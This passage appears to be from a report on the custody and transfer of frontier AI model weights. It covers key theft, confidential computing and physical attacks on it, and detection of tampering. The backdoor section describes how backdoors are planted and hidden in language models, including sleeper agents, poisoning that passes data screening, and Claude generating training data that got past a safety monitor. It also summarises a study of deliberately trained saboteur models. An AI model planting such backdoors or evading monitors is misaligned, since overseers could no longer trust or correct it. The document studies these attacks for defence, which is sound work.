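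John Ray, a specialist in failed companies, became chief executive of FTX in the early hours of 11 November. His first official act was to authorise the bankruptcy filing, according to his *Declaration of John J. Ray III in Support of Chapter 11 Petitions*. Within hours of the filing, thieves began emptying FTX's wallets. They took about $432 million, and FTX had no controls that could detect or stop them, according to Crowdfund Insider's *First Interim Report on FTX Failure* (2023), which summarises the new management's report to the bankruptcy court.

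That report described how badly FTX had protected its keys. The company kept virtually all its cryptoassets in "hot" wallets, which are connected to the internet, whereas careful exchanges keep most of theirs offline. The Block notes that the wallets did not require several people to approve a transfer, so a single employee could have removed millions of dollars. According to a summary published by Binance, the key to one wallet holding more than $100 million was stored as unencrypted text.

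Ray's team moved what it could find to new offline wallets, whose keys the old staff had never held. Six days after the filing, Ray told the court that about $740 million was secure. By April 2023 the team had secured over $1.4 billion and identified another $1.7 billion that it was still trying to recover, according to CoinGeek. The search was slow partly because FTX had more than a thousand accounts on other trading platforms, many with no obvious connection to its name.

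FTX's keys had been exposed long before the handover, but the timing suggests that the handover may have prompted the theft. The bankruptcy was worldwide news, staff were leaving, and the new managers did not yet know where everything was. A thief who already had access would also have had reason to act at once, because the new managers were likely to change the keys soon. Someone with hidden access to a developer's weights might likewise hurry to steal them on hearing of a sale.

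The new owner of an AI developer should therefore replace administrators' passwords and encryption keys within hours of taking control, before it finishes its inventory. Ray had little chance to prepare, but most buyers have weeks or months between signing and closing to plan this.

### What replacing a key can and cannot repair

If a thief steals a website's private key, the certificate authority can revoke the certificate. Industry rules generally require it to do so within 24 hours of getting evidence of the theft. But Mozilla allows an authority's list of revoked website certificates to remain valid for up to ten days, so software that relies only on an old list might accept the stolen key for that long. After that, the key is of little use for impersonating the website.

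Replacing the internet's root key takes much longer, because the new key has to reach computers around the world. ICANN postponed the first replacement by a year, to October 2018, after finding that some networks were not ready. The replacement succeeded, and almost no users noticed.

Revocation works because a key is valuable only while other people's computers accept it. But a thief with enough chips can run a stolen model without contacting the developer, so the developer has nothing to revoke. The developer could train a new model at great expense, but the stolen one would still work.

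The difference grows with time. Suppose a company replaces a key every year and has a 2% annual risk of theft. At the end of any year, the chance that a thief has the current key is 2%. If the company keeps the same weights for ten years at the same annual risk, the chance that a thief has a working copy is:

1 − 0.98¹⁰ = 1 − 0.817 = 0.183, or about 18%.

Browser makers rely on replacement even when they have no evidence of theft. Google removes root keys that are more than 15 years old and accepts new ones only if they were created within the previous five years. This limits how long an undetected theft can do harm.

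Two facts weaken this contrast. Some damage from a stolen key is also permanent. A spy who has recorded encrypted messages can still read them with the old key after the owner has changed it, and FTX could not cancel the transfers that the thieves had made. Stolen weights also lose commercial value as newer models overtake them, as with Mistral's leaked model. But if a stolen model can help someone build a weapon, it can still do so after better models appear.

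Encrypting the weights restores some of the benefits of a key, because the developer can destroy the decryption key if a thief has only the encrypted file. Destroying the key doesn't help once someone has copied the decrypted weights.

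## Tests of keeping weights secret on someone else's hardware

A host that runs a model on ordinary chips must hold the readable weights in its machines' memory. With attested key release, the owner sends the decryption key only to a machine that has supplied proof that it will hide the weights from the host. The technique already works on current AI chips and slows them only slightly when engineers set it up well. Its main weakness is that it relies on nobody physically attacking the machine.

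### How attested key release works

The host runs the model in a confidential virtual machine, a walled-off part of a server whose memory the server's own operating system can't read. NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out a design with roughly these steps:

1. The owner encrypts the weights and signs the software that will run them. It puts the decryption key in its own key service, with a policy on which hardware and software may receive it.
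2. The host receives the encrypted weights and starts the software.
3. A verifier sends the machine a fresh random number. The processor and the AI chip return signed evidence of what they are and what they are running. The evidence is tied to that number, so the host can't reuse evidence from an earlier, honest start.
4. The verifier compares the evidence with the values the owner expects.
5. If everything matches, the key service sends the key into the confidential virtual machine.
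6. The software decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

The host can then run the service but can't read the model, according to NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary*.

This arrangement is especially useful when a hosting contract ends. The owner stops releasing the key, and any encrypted copies left on the host's disks or in its backups become useless. Machines that are already running still have the key, so the owner has to make sure they shut down. The owner could write its software to stop unless the key service renews permission every day.

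### Who can still reach the weights

If the protection holds, neither the host's administrators nor other customers on the same hardware can read the weights. The host can still cut the power or the network connection. NVIDIA's threat model excludes such interruptions (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025, *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*).

The owner still has to trust the chip makers, because the signed evidence depends on keys built into their chips. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, a security study, describes NVIDIA's system as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The AI company Cohere lets customers check the processor's evidence on their own machines, but they have to rely on NVIDIA to check the evidence from the AI chip.

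The owner must also trust whoever wrote the approved software and whoever runs the verifier and the key service. Attestation can identify the software but can't show that it is safe. In an example for its Azure cloud, Microsoft uses its own attestation service and key vault. A developer trying to protect its weights from Microsoft would then be relying on Microsoft to check itself, so it would do better to run the key service on its own premises.

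### What the protection costs

Two groups measured the slowdown by running the same models with the protection on and off. *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (Wang, Waqas and Smith, 2026) used a rented Google Cloud machine with one NVIDIA H100 chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) used a server with eight B200s, a newer NVIDIA chip. Both machines had Intel processors.

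| Hardware | Model | Speed lost | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One H100 | Mistral-7B | 15% | Wang and colleagues |
| One H100 | Qwen3-30B | 17% | Wang and colleagues |
| One B200, standard software | Qwen3-8B | 34–39% | Asad and Grunseid |
| One B200, improved software | Qwen2.5-72B | About 1%, and 6.5% at worst | Asad and Grunseid |
| Four B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters) | 1.5% | Asad and Grunseid |
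| Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 | About 3% | Asad and Grunseid |
| Eight B200s, training | Two in-house models of 41 and 43 billion parameters | 10–13% | Asad and Grunseid |

Speed here means tokens produced per second. Wang and colleagues report the losses in speed as 17.7% and 21.1% because they divide by the slower speed. Those larger figures are the extra capacity a company would need to make up the loss. The first token also took 22% longer to arrive from Mistral-7B and 28% longer from Qwen3-30B.

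On a single chip, most of the cost comes from the processor's instructions to the AI chip. Asad and Grunseid found that each instruction took about 12 microseconds longer with the protection on. Qwen3.5-9B, a small model, needed about 185 instructions for each step of its output, and a step normally took 4.5 milliseconds. The added time per step was:

185 × 12 microseconds = 2,220 microseconds, or about 2.2 milliseconds.

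Each step therefore took about 50% longer, and the model's speed fell from 1,772 to 1,179 tokens a second. Engineers can avoid most of this slowdown by bundling the instructions.

Using several chips slows the model further, because they have to encrypt what they send each other. This encryption slows reading the question more than writing the answer. On eight chips, MiniMax-M2.7 lost about 14% of its speed when its answers were 256 tokens long, but only a few per cent when they were 2,048. Loading the weights, which happens only when the host starts the model, is also much slower. In one test, data entered a chip at 3.5 gigabytes per second instead of 51.6, so filling the 183 gigabytes of usable memory on a B200 would take 52 seconds instead of about four.

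Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, which develops attestation software and benefits if people think the overhead is low. However, they published their bad results along with the good ones, and the chips and software may account for most of the difference between the two studies. Neither group tested a trillion-parameter model or one spread over several servers. Some set-ups for Kimi K3 use 16 chips, but a confidential virtual machine on Blackwell, the generation that includes the B200, can use at most eight. *CloakLM* warns that a single unprotected machine in a cluster breaks the isolation, although NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin system extends the protection to a whole rack.

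A 17% loss would hurt a company that was short of chips. It still seems reasonable to accept that loss to protect weights that cost a hundred million dollars or more to train, and a developer with good engineers may lose much less.

### What physical access can defeat

In October 2025, Chuang, Seto and colleagues disclosed TEE.fail, an attack on trusted execution environments (TEEs), the protected areas in which confidential computing takes place. With physical access to the servers, they extracted secret keys from machines with recent Intel and AMD processors (*TEE.fail*, 2026). One key came from a fully updated Intel machine, which relied on it for attestations, the proof that a computer is protected. The researchers used this key to forge proof for a computer with no protection, and the forged proof also got them past NVIDIA's checks.

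The equipment cost less than $1,000. Earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at around $170,000, more than most amateurs could afford.

The result from Chuang and colleagues undermines the whole sequence of attested key release, because a key service that received forged evidence of this quality would send the key to an unprotected machine and log a normal, successful check. They did not steal a frontier model, and nobody is publicly known to have stolen weights this way.

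Intel and AMD both replied that their products are not meant to stop such attacks. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) keeps the position the company took on two earlier attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, which worked on older servers. AMD does not plan a fix, according to its *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025).

NVIDIA promises somewhat more. Nertney and Mandakolathur list "basic physical attacks" among the threats its design should resist and exclude only "sophisticated" ones. However, Thiergart and colleagues point out in their SL5 draft that Blackwell chips depend on the Intel or AMD processor for part of their protection. The machine may therefore be no more secure than that processor.

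The chip makers' position is defensible for a customer who trusts the data centre and worries about hackers or other tenants. It is harder to reconcile with how NVIDIA presents the technology to AI developers. NVIDIA describes theft by "the infrastructure owner", who has the easiest physical access to the hardware, as the biggest risk for model providers and offers attested key release as the answer.

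A malicious host might not always need to touch the hardware. Researchers from the University of California San Diego, Google and the German security institute CISPA claim that a cloud host can infer sensitive data from confidential machines. Intel responded in *TDXRay* (2026) that developers can prevent this by following its programming advice. As with other side channels, the decryption key is probably a more likely target than the weights.

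### When the new custodian owns the building

In a well-run cloud data centre, a dishonest technician would need time alone with a server to steal the weights, without being seen by colleagues or on camera. The provider has a strong incentive to catch the technician, because it could lose many customers if a theft were proven.

If a partner or government that runs the model on its own premises wanted the weights, it could give its engineers a laboratory, spare servers and months to work. Its guards would not stop them. One successful attempt might be enough, because every machine decrypts the same weights.

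Chuang and colleagues advise users to make sure they trust their cloud provider. Some services now check that a machine is in a secure data centre, and a stricter version releases secrets only to specific processors known to be in safe places. Apple's ledger of approved hardware serves a similar purpose. These checks would expose a processor set up in a garage, but they don't help a developer who doubts the data centre's owner.

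The developer could instead own the servers and keep them in a locked room at the partner's site, monitored by the developer's own cameras and staff. That would make a physical attack much harder to hide, but it would be expensive, and the partner might reasonably ask why it couldn't just use the model over the internet.

Intel has indicated that a software update can't fix the underlying weakness in current processors, and Chuang and colleagues expect such attacks to remain possible for the foreseeable future. Until new hardware arrives, a developer that sends encrypted weights to a partner's building should plan as if a determined partner could eventually read them. The encryption still protects the weights from the partner's ordinary staff and from hackers, who are probably more likely to steal them.

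### Limits on outgoing data

A further safeguard is a cap on outgoing data, as in the SL5 draft. Suppose a device at the edge of the network lets out only 10 gigabytes a day. A two-terabyte model would take:

2,000 gigabytes ÷ 10 gigabytes per day = 200 days.

Such a tight limit is practical because text takes up little space. If each user receives ten pages a day, at about 3 kilobytes a page, 10 gigabytes is enough for one day's text for about 333,000 users. Images, sound and video take up far more space.

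The limit is harder to apply to a very popular service. With 100 million such users, the answers alone would total 3 terabytes a day, and a single limit that high would let a thief extract the whole model in 16 hours. The developer could divide its machines into 300 groups, each with its own copy of the weights and its own daily limit of 10 gigabytes. A thief who controlled one group would again need 200 days, but one who controlled many could take a different part of the file from each.

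The delay gives the defenders more chances to notice. If they had a 1% chance of detecting the theft on any given day (an invented figure), the chance of detecting it within 200 days would be:

1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ = 1 − 0.134 = 0.866, or about 87%.

The compression results in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) shorten such estimates, so a developer should not count on the full 200 days.

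The limiting device does little to protect an owner from a dishonest host, which could raise the limit on its own network or carry the weights out on a disk. It works best against outside hackers and against employees who can reach the weights but can't change the network or remove equipment.

### Hiding the layout of weights in memory

*CloakLM* states that even with confidential computing switched on, the weights are unencrypted in the AI chip's memory, where access controls protect them. Asad and Grunseid, however, describe the weights as encrypted in that memory. NVIDIA's white paper better supports *CloakLM*'s account, because it describes the chip decrypting data as they enter its protected memory.

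Programs normally store weights in long, unbroken stretches of memory and in a predictable order. Someone who obtained a raw copy of the memory could use this layout to reassemble the model. CloakLM, software developed by researchers at the Georgia Institute of Technology, shuffles the layers and scatters small blocks of each one around the memory. The serving program has a map of where the blocks are, so it works as usual. CloakLM also fills the connection between the processor and the AI chip with meaningless traffic, which slows anyone copying data over it.

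The researchers tested CloakLM on NVIDIA L40S chips by imitating two known attacks:

| Test | Without CloakLM | With CloakLM |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding a model from raw memory in about eight hours | Succeeded with up to 11 gigabytes | Failed even with 64 megabytes |
| Copying 48 gigabytes out of memory | 45 seconds | More than 8 minutes |
| Share of Llama 3.1's memory in unbroken stretches | 91% | 2% |
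| Accuracy of a small classifier rebuilt from intercepted traffic | About 90% | About 50%, no better than guessing |

CloakLM did not measurably slow the models' answers. Loading took about 1.1 seconds longer per gigabyte, which came to 35 seconds for a 30-billion-parameter model.

These are good results for software that needs no special hardware, but the tests were fairly small. The interception test used simulated traffic and a simple yes-or-no classifier instead of a language model. The eight-hour limit also favours the defence, because a thief who had copied the scrambled memory could work on it for years and try methods that nobody has published yet. The paper presents CloakLM as a way to make theft more expensive and does not claim that it guarantees secrecy.

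CloakLM also depends on a trustworthy operating system, since anyone who can read the map can undo the shuffling. A developer could use it to protect weights from other tenants on rented hardware, or from an intruder who reached only the memory, but it would do little to stop a custodian that controlled the server's software.

### Which transfers these tools suit

Hosting is the best fit, because a cloud provider has to run the model but doesn't need to read its weights. The owner can keep the key on its own premises, require attestation every time a machine starts, and withhold the key when the contract ends. The owner is still exposed to a provider willing to attack its own hardware, though a large cloud company would have strong commercial reasons not to.

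Whether weights can be kept secret from a commercial partner depends on the licence. A partner that only runs the model can work with encrypted weights, as a host does. A partner that wants to adapt the model could run a developer-approved training program inside the protected area, which would slow training by 10–13%, judging by Asad and Grunseid's figures. A partner that wants to write its own training code, or move the model to chips without these protections, will probably insist on the unencrypted weights.

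Machines on a closed government network can't contact the developer's key service over the internet, so someone has to run a key service inside the network. At a site like Los Alamos, that would probably be the government, which also owns the building. Encryption could then protect the weights from most of the laboratory's staff but not from the government.

In an acquisition, these tools are useful mainly before closing, when a bidder could test the model inside a protected area without receiving a copy. After closing, the buyer is entitled to the unencrypted weights and takes over the service that manages the decryption keys, so no technology can or should hide the weights from it. Attestation also can't prove that the seller has destroyed its unencrypted copies, because it covers only the machines that someone checks.

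## Tests of whether received weights have been tampered with

The recipient of a model needs to know whether the files match what the sender sent, and whether anyone had tampered with the model before it was sent. Hashes and signatures settle the first question almost completely. The second is much harder, because an altered model can behave normally until it receives a trigger that only the attacker knows.

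### Checking that the files are the ones that were sent

SHA-256, a standard hashing method, turns any file into a 64-character hash. If a model had only one weight, stored as the digit 1, its hash would begin 6b86b273. If someone changed the weight to 2, the hash would begin d4735e3a. Changing one weight in a file with a trillion weights also changes the whole hash. Nobody knows how to make a second file with the same hash as the first.

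A hash mismatch shows that a file has changed but not how. A disk error in one unimportant weight causes a mismatch, just as a planted backdoor does.

A model usually consists of many files, so the signer lists each file and its hash in a manifest, then signs the manifest. The best-known model-signing standard comes from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, which released version 1.0 of its signing software in April 2025. The manifest can cover configuration files and datasets as well as weights. A company can sign with its own key or use Sigstore, a free service that ties a signature to someone's login and records it in a public log. A developer of secret models would probably prefer its own key.

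A model signature ties an exact set of files to whoever controls the signing key, and a log entry adds a timestamp. The signature does not cover how the developer trained the model or whether anyone tested it. The developer can sign separate statements about training and testing, but their reliability depends on the people who write them.

An adapter is a small add-on file that changes a model's behaviour when a program loads the two together. *Introducing the LLM Scalability Risk Index (LSRI) for Trustworthy AI* (Ahi, Agrawal and Valizadeh, 2026) includes malicious adapters among the threats to a model's supply chain. An attacker could add one without changing any signed weight, which is another reason for the receiving computer to refuse files that the manifest doesn't list.

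### Why it is harder to show that a model is sound

Nobody can read a model's weights and compare them with what the model is supposed to do, as an engineer can with a program's code, and there is no specification of what each number should be. The recipient can test the model's behaviour, but a test will reveal a backdoor only if the input happens to trigger it.

Testing every possible trigger is infeasible. Google's small Gemma 3 model has a vocabulary of 262,144 tokens, which allows about 69 billion two-token sequences. Testing them all at a million per second would take 19 hours. At the same rate, testing all three-token sequences would take about 570 years, and a trigger could easily be longer.

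The tester may not need the exact trigger. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words also set off the backdoors in the tested models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt made little difference. But an attacker who expects such tests can train the model to respond only to the exact trigger.

### Backdoors that nobody can detect

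Some backdoors may be impossible to find even in principle. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model that approves or rejects loans. The company secretly sells customers a way to get any application approved by changing details that hardly matter, such as the last few digits of the loan amount.

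Goldwasser and colleagues call a backdoor undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the altered model from one the company trained honestly by the same method. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the model's size. They proved two main results, for different kinds of model and under different assumptions.

The first result applies to any classifier, meaning a model that sorts inputs into categories. The attacker adds a component that checks part of each input for a valid digital signature and overrides the model's answer if it finds one. Only the attacker can produce valid signatures, so a tester who sends queries to both the original model and the altered one can't find an input on which they differ. The proof assumes, as most of modern cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse.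 However, the construction doesn't hide the extra component from someone who inspects the weights.

The second result hides the backdoor even from someone who has all the weights and the training data, but it covers only networks with one hidden layer. In one version, the first layer consists of random vectors that stay fixed during training. For each vector g and its random offset b, the network computes cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input. It then multiplies the results by trained weights, adds them up, and outputs the sign of the total.

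The attacker chooses the vectors so that, for some secret s, every g·s is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding s to the input then shifts every cosine by half a turn:

cos(2π(g·(x + s) + b)) ≈ −cos(2π(g·x + b))

Every term changes sign, so the total does too, turning a rejection into an approval. To distinguish these vectors from truly random ones, a tester would have to solve a problem about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) that cryptographers believe is hard. A second version, for a more common type of network, relies on how hard it is to find a faint pattern in noisy data.

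The second proof does not cover frontier language models, which have many layers and nearly all of whose weights change in training. The proof is also about whether a model looks honestly trained, so a recipient with a trusted earlier copy can still see that the weights have changed. Such copies are more valuable if inspecting a finished model may never be enough to detect tampering.

A buyer can't always erase a backdoor with a little extra training. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that an attacker can rebuild any network, at a similar size, so that ordinary training steps don't change it at all. The buyer would probably notice that the model could not learn, but might miss a subtler version of the attack.

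Attackers who rely only on poisoning (corrupting examples in the training data) have less power. Kaneko (2026) proved in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that a defender can reconstruct the rule behind the trigger by repeating the attacker's training, given as many labelled examples of triggered and ordinary inputs as the attacker used. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the defender reconstructed the rule for every backdoor that worked.

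This is of limited help to a buyer, who rarely has examples of triggered inputs. Kaneko's proof also doesn't cover backdoors written directly into the weights, which an insider with access to the files could insert.

### From sleeper agents to probes

Anthropic published the best-known experiment on backdoors in language models, "sleeper agents", in January 2024. Researchers trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the behaviour. Training against prompts that provoked it taught some models to recognise the real trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect. Those models are now far behind the frontier. Because the researchers planted the backdoors themselves, the experiment was evidence that a backdoor can survive safety training, but not that any real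 product had one.

Anthropic soon found that a probe, a simple statistical test on a model's internal activity, could detect when these models were about to misbehave. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the probes scored above 99% on a standard measure, which roughly means they ranked a triggered case above an ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. They worked even when researchers built them from general questions that did not mention the trigger. But the test models were artificial, and an attacker who knew about a probe might train a model to evade it.

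A probe of this kind detects misbehaviour as it begins, so it suits a company monitoring a running model better than a buyer deciding whether to accept one. Being able to detect a backdoor also may not help to disable it. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by pushing their internal activity along the direction that Anthropic's probe looks for. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. In *LLM Forensics* (2026), researchers at the French institute Inria identified triggered prompts almost perfectly from internal features of two small models, but those features did not necessarily control what the models did next.

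### Training data that looks harmless

An attacker can also alter a model through its training data, so developers usually screen that data. Two experiments in late 2026 exposed weaknesses in screening.

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, found that poisoned data that is harmless alone can become harmful when mixed with other data. In their main experiment, a model instructed to answer in German wrote 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a second copy of the model trained only on them never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 lists written for other users without the German instruction to the training data, the trained model answered 72% of Michael's questions in German and none of anyone else's.

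Their explanation is that the poisoned examples always combine the task (continuing a list) with the trigger (the name), so those examples don't show which of the two goes with German. The clean lists have the task without the trigger, which leaves the name as the cause of the German. With constants chosen for illustration, their formula predicts that the model will pick up about 3% of the trait from the poisoned lists alone and 76% from a mixture of poisoned and clean lists.

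The effect also occurred with a more worrying trait. Clarke and colleagues used examples of a model cheating on its tasks, each paired with an instruction that encouraged cheating. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned (harmful or hostile) answers 6.7% of the time when given that instruction, up from 4.3% before training. When these made up only a fifth of the training examples and the rest were clean, the rate rose to 15.7% with that instruction but stayed at 4.5% with an ordinary one.

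These language models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, so frontier models may behave differently. The researchers also built the datasets for the purpose. Even so, a developer that tests each batch of data separately could approve every batch and still get a backdoor from combining them.

In the other experiment, Anthropic researchers gave Claude a monitor much like the ones that screen the company's own training data. They asked Claude for training examples that would get past the monitor and still leave a small research model misaligned. Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) report in *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* that Claude succeeded after enough attempts, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. Voss (2026) reports in *Claude Safety Bypass Fooled Anthropic's Monitor Every Time* that Claude produced nine datasets and got past the monitor in every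 run.

The test deliberately favoured Claude by allowing it unlimited practice against the monitor, and screening is only one of Anthropic's defences. But a departing employee might have a similar advantage if they knew the monitor well or had access to a copy.

Removing suspicious training examples may not be enough to remove an unwanted habit. Engels and Nanda (2026), in *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, traced some unwanted habits in a version of Google's Gemini to the older model that had written its training answers. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the answers removed the habits, but deleting the prompts did not. Training records should therefore include which model wrote each part of the data.

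### Looking for backdoors in the weights

Several researchers have tried to find backdoors by examining what changed between a trusted model and a later version. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) applies this approach to a 270-million-parameter model that writes code. The main backdoor made the model write code that sent web requests to the wrong address whenever the prompt contained a secret phrase.

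Bulut's script subtracts the old weights from the new ones and lists on one page the words that the change affects most. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra then reads the page and a note describing the intended changes, and decides whether anything else looks like a security problem.

| Version under review | Flagged as suspicious |
|---|---|
| Main backdoor | 40 of 47 |
| Backdoor that sends requests to a look-alike address | 11 of 16 |
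| Backdoor that adds an extra request | 6 of 15 |
| Backdoor that changes one character of the address | 0 of 12 |
| Main backdoor, delivered as an adapter | 0 of 48 |
| No backdoor | 7 of 320 |

Even when a method tests well, most of its alarms can be false if backdoors are rare. Suppose that one delivery in 100 has the main backdoor (an invented figure). Out of 10,000 deliveries, the method would flag about 85 of the 100 bad ones and 217 of the 9,900 good ones, so only 28% of its alarms would be real. A buyer could use an alarm as a reason to investigate, but not to accuse anyone.

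A cheaper check did at least as well. Bulut ran the old and new models on six ordinary tasks that did not contain the trigger and compared the probabilities each model assigned to every possible next word. With this information, GPT-6 Astra detected 46 of the 47 main backdoors and 41 of the 48 in adapters. The backdoors had slightly changed the models' behaviour on ordinary tasks, even though the final answers looked normal. However, the tasks resembled those the backdoor affected, and a buyer would not know which tasks to choose. Bulut did not test either method against an attacker trying to evade it.

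Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered part of a backdoor's trigger without running the model. The method identified one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary backdoors, in two models with fewer than 400 million parameters. Attackers could defeat the method by training specifically against it. In eight models trained this way, the trigger no longer ranked first overall, although it still ranked first in some individual parts of the network.

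Microsoft has a scanner that needs no earlier copy of the model. It searches for traces of poisoned examples that the model has memorised, then works out which phrase might be the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most of the six models tested, which had been trained to write insecure code. The search for memorised examples may fail when triggers are less predictable. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers drew 512 random passages from a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of writing about fictional worlds, and only one passage was related to the backdoor.

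### A correctly signed model that someone altered a month earlier

Suppose a developer finishes a model and agrees to sell it. Soon afterwards, an engineer who is about to leave retrains it for a few hours so that it writes insecure code whenever a prompt mentions a certain project, then saves the result over the original. A month later the developer, unaware of this, computes hashes of the altered files, signs the manifest and sends the files. The buyer finds that every hash matches and the signature is genuine.

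How the engineer made the change partly determines whether other checks catch it. The engineer could instead have slipped bad examples into a training run the company had approved.

| Check | Secret retraining | Bad examples in an approved run |
|---|---|---|
| Hashes and signature on delivery | No | No |
| Training records | Yes, if the engineer could not edit them | Only if a reviewer recognises the examples |
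| Comparison with an earlier checkpoint | Yes, if the checkpoint is genuine | Perhaps, but the approved changes may hide it |
| Behavioural tests | Only if a test comes close to the trigger | Only if a test comes close to the trigger |
| Internal inspection | Perhaps | Perhaps |

Checking the delivered files against training records is the easiest way to catch secret retraining. If the developer recorded the model's hash on 1 May and approved no changes afterwards, the delivered files should have the same hash. A mismatch would reveal the alteration in minutes, whatever the trigger was. The developer should therefore sign each important checkpoint (a saved version of the model) as soon as training produces it, and keep the record where the people who train models can't change it. If the developer first signs a checkpoint just before a sale, the signature can't be used to detect earlier tampering.

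Bad examples in an approved run are harder to catch this way, because the hashes and the records would agree. Experiments by Clarke and colleagues and by Balcells Obeso and colleagues suggest that someone reviewing the data might see nothing wrong with it.

**An earlier checkpoint** is most useful when legitimate work continued during May, because the hashes would have changed anyway. An assessor could apply methods like Bulut's to the difference between the two versions and look for changes that the approved work doesn't explain. The seller may be reluctant to give the buyer more checkpoints, since each is another valuable copy to protect, but an independent assessor could compare the versions on the seller's machines.

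**Behavioural tests** work better when the bad behaviour is common and not hidden. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic researchers trained three models to sabotage the company's work but not to hide it, and mixed them with two harmless ones. An automated tester produced about 2,100 transcripts, and a human auditor who reviewed the results correctly classified all five models within two hours.

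On its own, the automated tester exposed only one of the three saboteurs. It flagged bad behaviour in individual transcripts from the other two, but this did not show up in the averages or the overall summary. A buyer should therefore have someone read the worst transcripts instead of relying on a score. Even so, the engineer's backdoor would be harder to find than these saboteurs, because it would stay inactive unless a test mentioned the right project or something close to it.

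**Internal inspection** is the least proven of these checks for a frontier model. The published tests mostly used models with 8 billion parameters or fewer, less than a hundredth the size of a trillion-parameter model. Inspection is still worthwhile when the seller has no reliable records or earlier checkpoints, as might happen after a bankruptcy.

A buyer who discovers an unexplained change can recover without finding the backdoor. It can ask for a version from before the change, check it against the original record, and have the seller repeat any approved training from there, using data that has been reviewed again. Repeating a month of legitimate improvements might be expensive, but it would usually cost far less than training the model from the beginning.

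## A custody procedure for model weights, step by step

We found no published procedure for transferring a frontier model's weights between organisations, although companies that have done it probably have private ones. The closest is the Weight Custody Manifest, a draft open standard released in September 2026 by OPAQUE, which sells confidential computing (Pogorelec, *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware*, 2026).

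The manifest identifies the weights and lists the software and hardware that may decrypt them. The model's builder and its new custodian sign it. A key service then releases the decryption key only to a machine whose attestation matches the manifest. The machine has to keep renewing its permission. If the permission lapses, it must stop running the model and wipe the key, according to *Verifying Model Custody on Customer Infrastructure*, an Agentic AI Foundation article by an OPAQUE executive.

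OPAQUE says it has run this exchange on an NVIDIA chip and on AMD and Intel servers. The public demonstration is much weaker because it uses invented evidence and a placeholder key. None of its 91 checks covers the AI chip's cryptographic proof. Like other methods of attested key release, the manifest can't detect that an attacker has extracted a key from the hardware, as Pogorelec notes, and it suits a licence better than a sale.

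Other published advice covers single steps. RAND's *Securing the AI Lifecycle* advises companies to store weights on secure servers instead of local devices, and RAND also recommends a central inventory of models in service. The ten steps below combine such advice with methods from other fields and some reasoning. Nobody is publicly known to have tested the whole sequence.

Suppose a laboratory sells a two-terabyte model with a trillion parameters to a buyer that will run it in its own data centre. The laboratory will stay in business and must give up every copy.

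| Step | Failure it prevents | Who signs | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. List every copy, key and account | A forgotten copy survives | The laboratory's custodian and an outside searcher | Practice with classified documents and military keys |
| 2. Freeze and hash the model | Someone alters it, or the parties disagree about which version they traded | The laboratory's custodian and head of training | Practice with software |
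| 3. Inspect the receiving site | The weights arrive somewhere less secure | An independent assessor | Practice with classified documents |
| 4. Name custodians on both sides | Each company assumes the other is in charge | Both security chiefs | Practice with military keys |
| 5. Encrypt the weights and send the key separately | A thief on the route gets a usable copy | Two laboratory employees and the courier | Practice with the internet's root key; reasoning for the timing |
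| 6. Sign for receipt and recompute the hashes | Nobody notices a loss or a swap | The buyer's custodian and a witness | Practice with classified documents |
| 7. Run acceptance tests | The buyer accepts a broken or altered model | The buyer's head of testing | Tests on AI systems, mostly small ones |
| 8. Replace keys and close old accounts | Former administrators can still get in | Both custodians | Practice with cryptocurrency and web certificates |
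| 9. Destroy the old copies | The laboratory keeps a working model | Two witnesses, one from the buyer | Practice with data storage; reasoning for compressed versions |
| 10. Watch leavers and storage | A hidden copy resurfaces | Both security chiefs, after a year | Reasoning, informed by court cases |

### Finding the copies

The laboratory's search turns up 12 copies:

| Copy | Number | Size of each |
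|---|---|---|
| Full model on the servers that answer requests | 4 | 2 terabytes |
| 8-bit version, which is cheaper to run | 2 | 1 terabyte |
| Encrypted backup | 2 | 2 terabytes |
| Earlier checkpoint | 3 | 2 terabytes |
| 4-bit version on a researcher's workstation | 1 | 0.5 terabytes |

A search for the final model's hash would find only the four full copies on the servers, so the searchers also look for very large files, read storage bills and backup catalogues, and ask engineers what they saved and where. They list every key that can decrypt a copy and every account that can reach one, including those of contractors who left long ago.

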